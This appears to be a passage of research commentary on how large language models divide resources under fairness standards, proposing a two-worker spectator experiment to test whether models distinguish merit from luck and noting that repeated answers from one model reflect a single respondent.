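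In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) had models divide resources and checked whether the divisions left everyone equally satisfied, left nobody preferring another person's share, or did as much as possible for the worst-off person. The divisions didn't match people's preferences, and the models failed to use money to make up for unequal shares of other goods. Some models behaved very differently when they chose from a list of possible divisions instead of proposing one.

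None of those three standards depends on whether anyone earned their share, so they can't show whether a model separates merit from luck. Researchers could test this using the two-worker spectator experiment, by giving a model both the lottery and the contest and varying the wording and the starting split. They would have to interpret the results differently, however. The share of human spectators who split the money equally is an estimate of how common that view is. But a thousand answers from one model all come from a single respondent, so if 60% of them split the money equally, that may reflect the wording of the prompts more than the views of any population.
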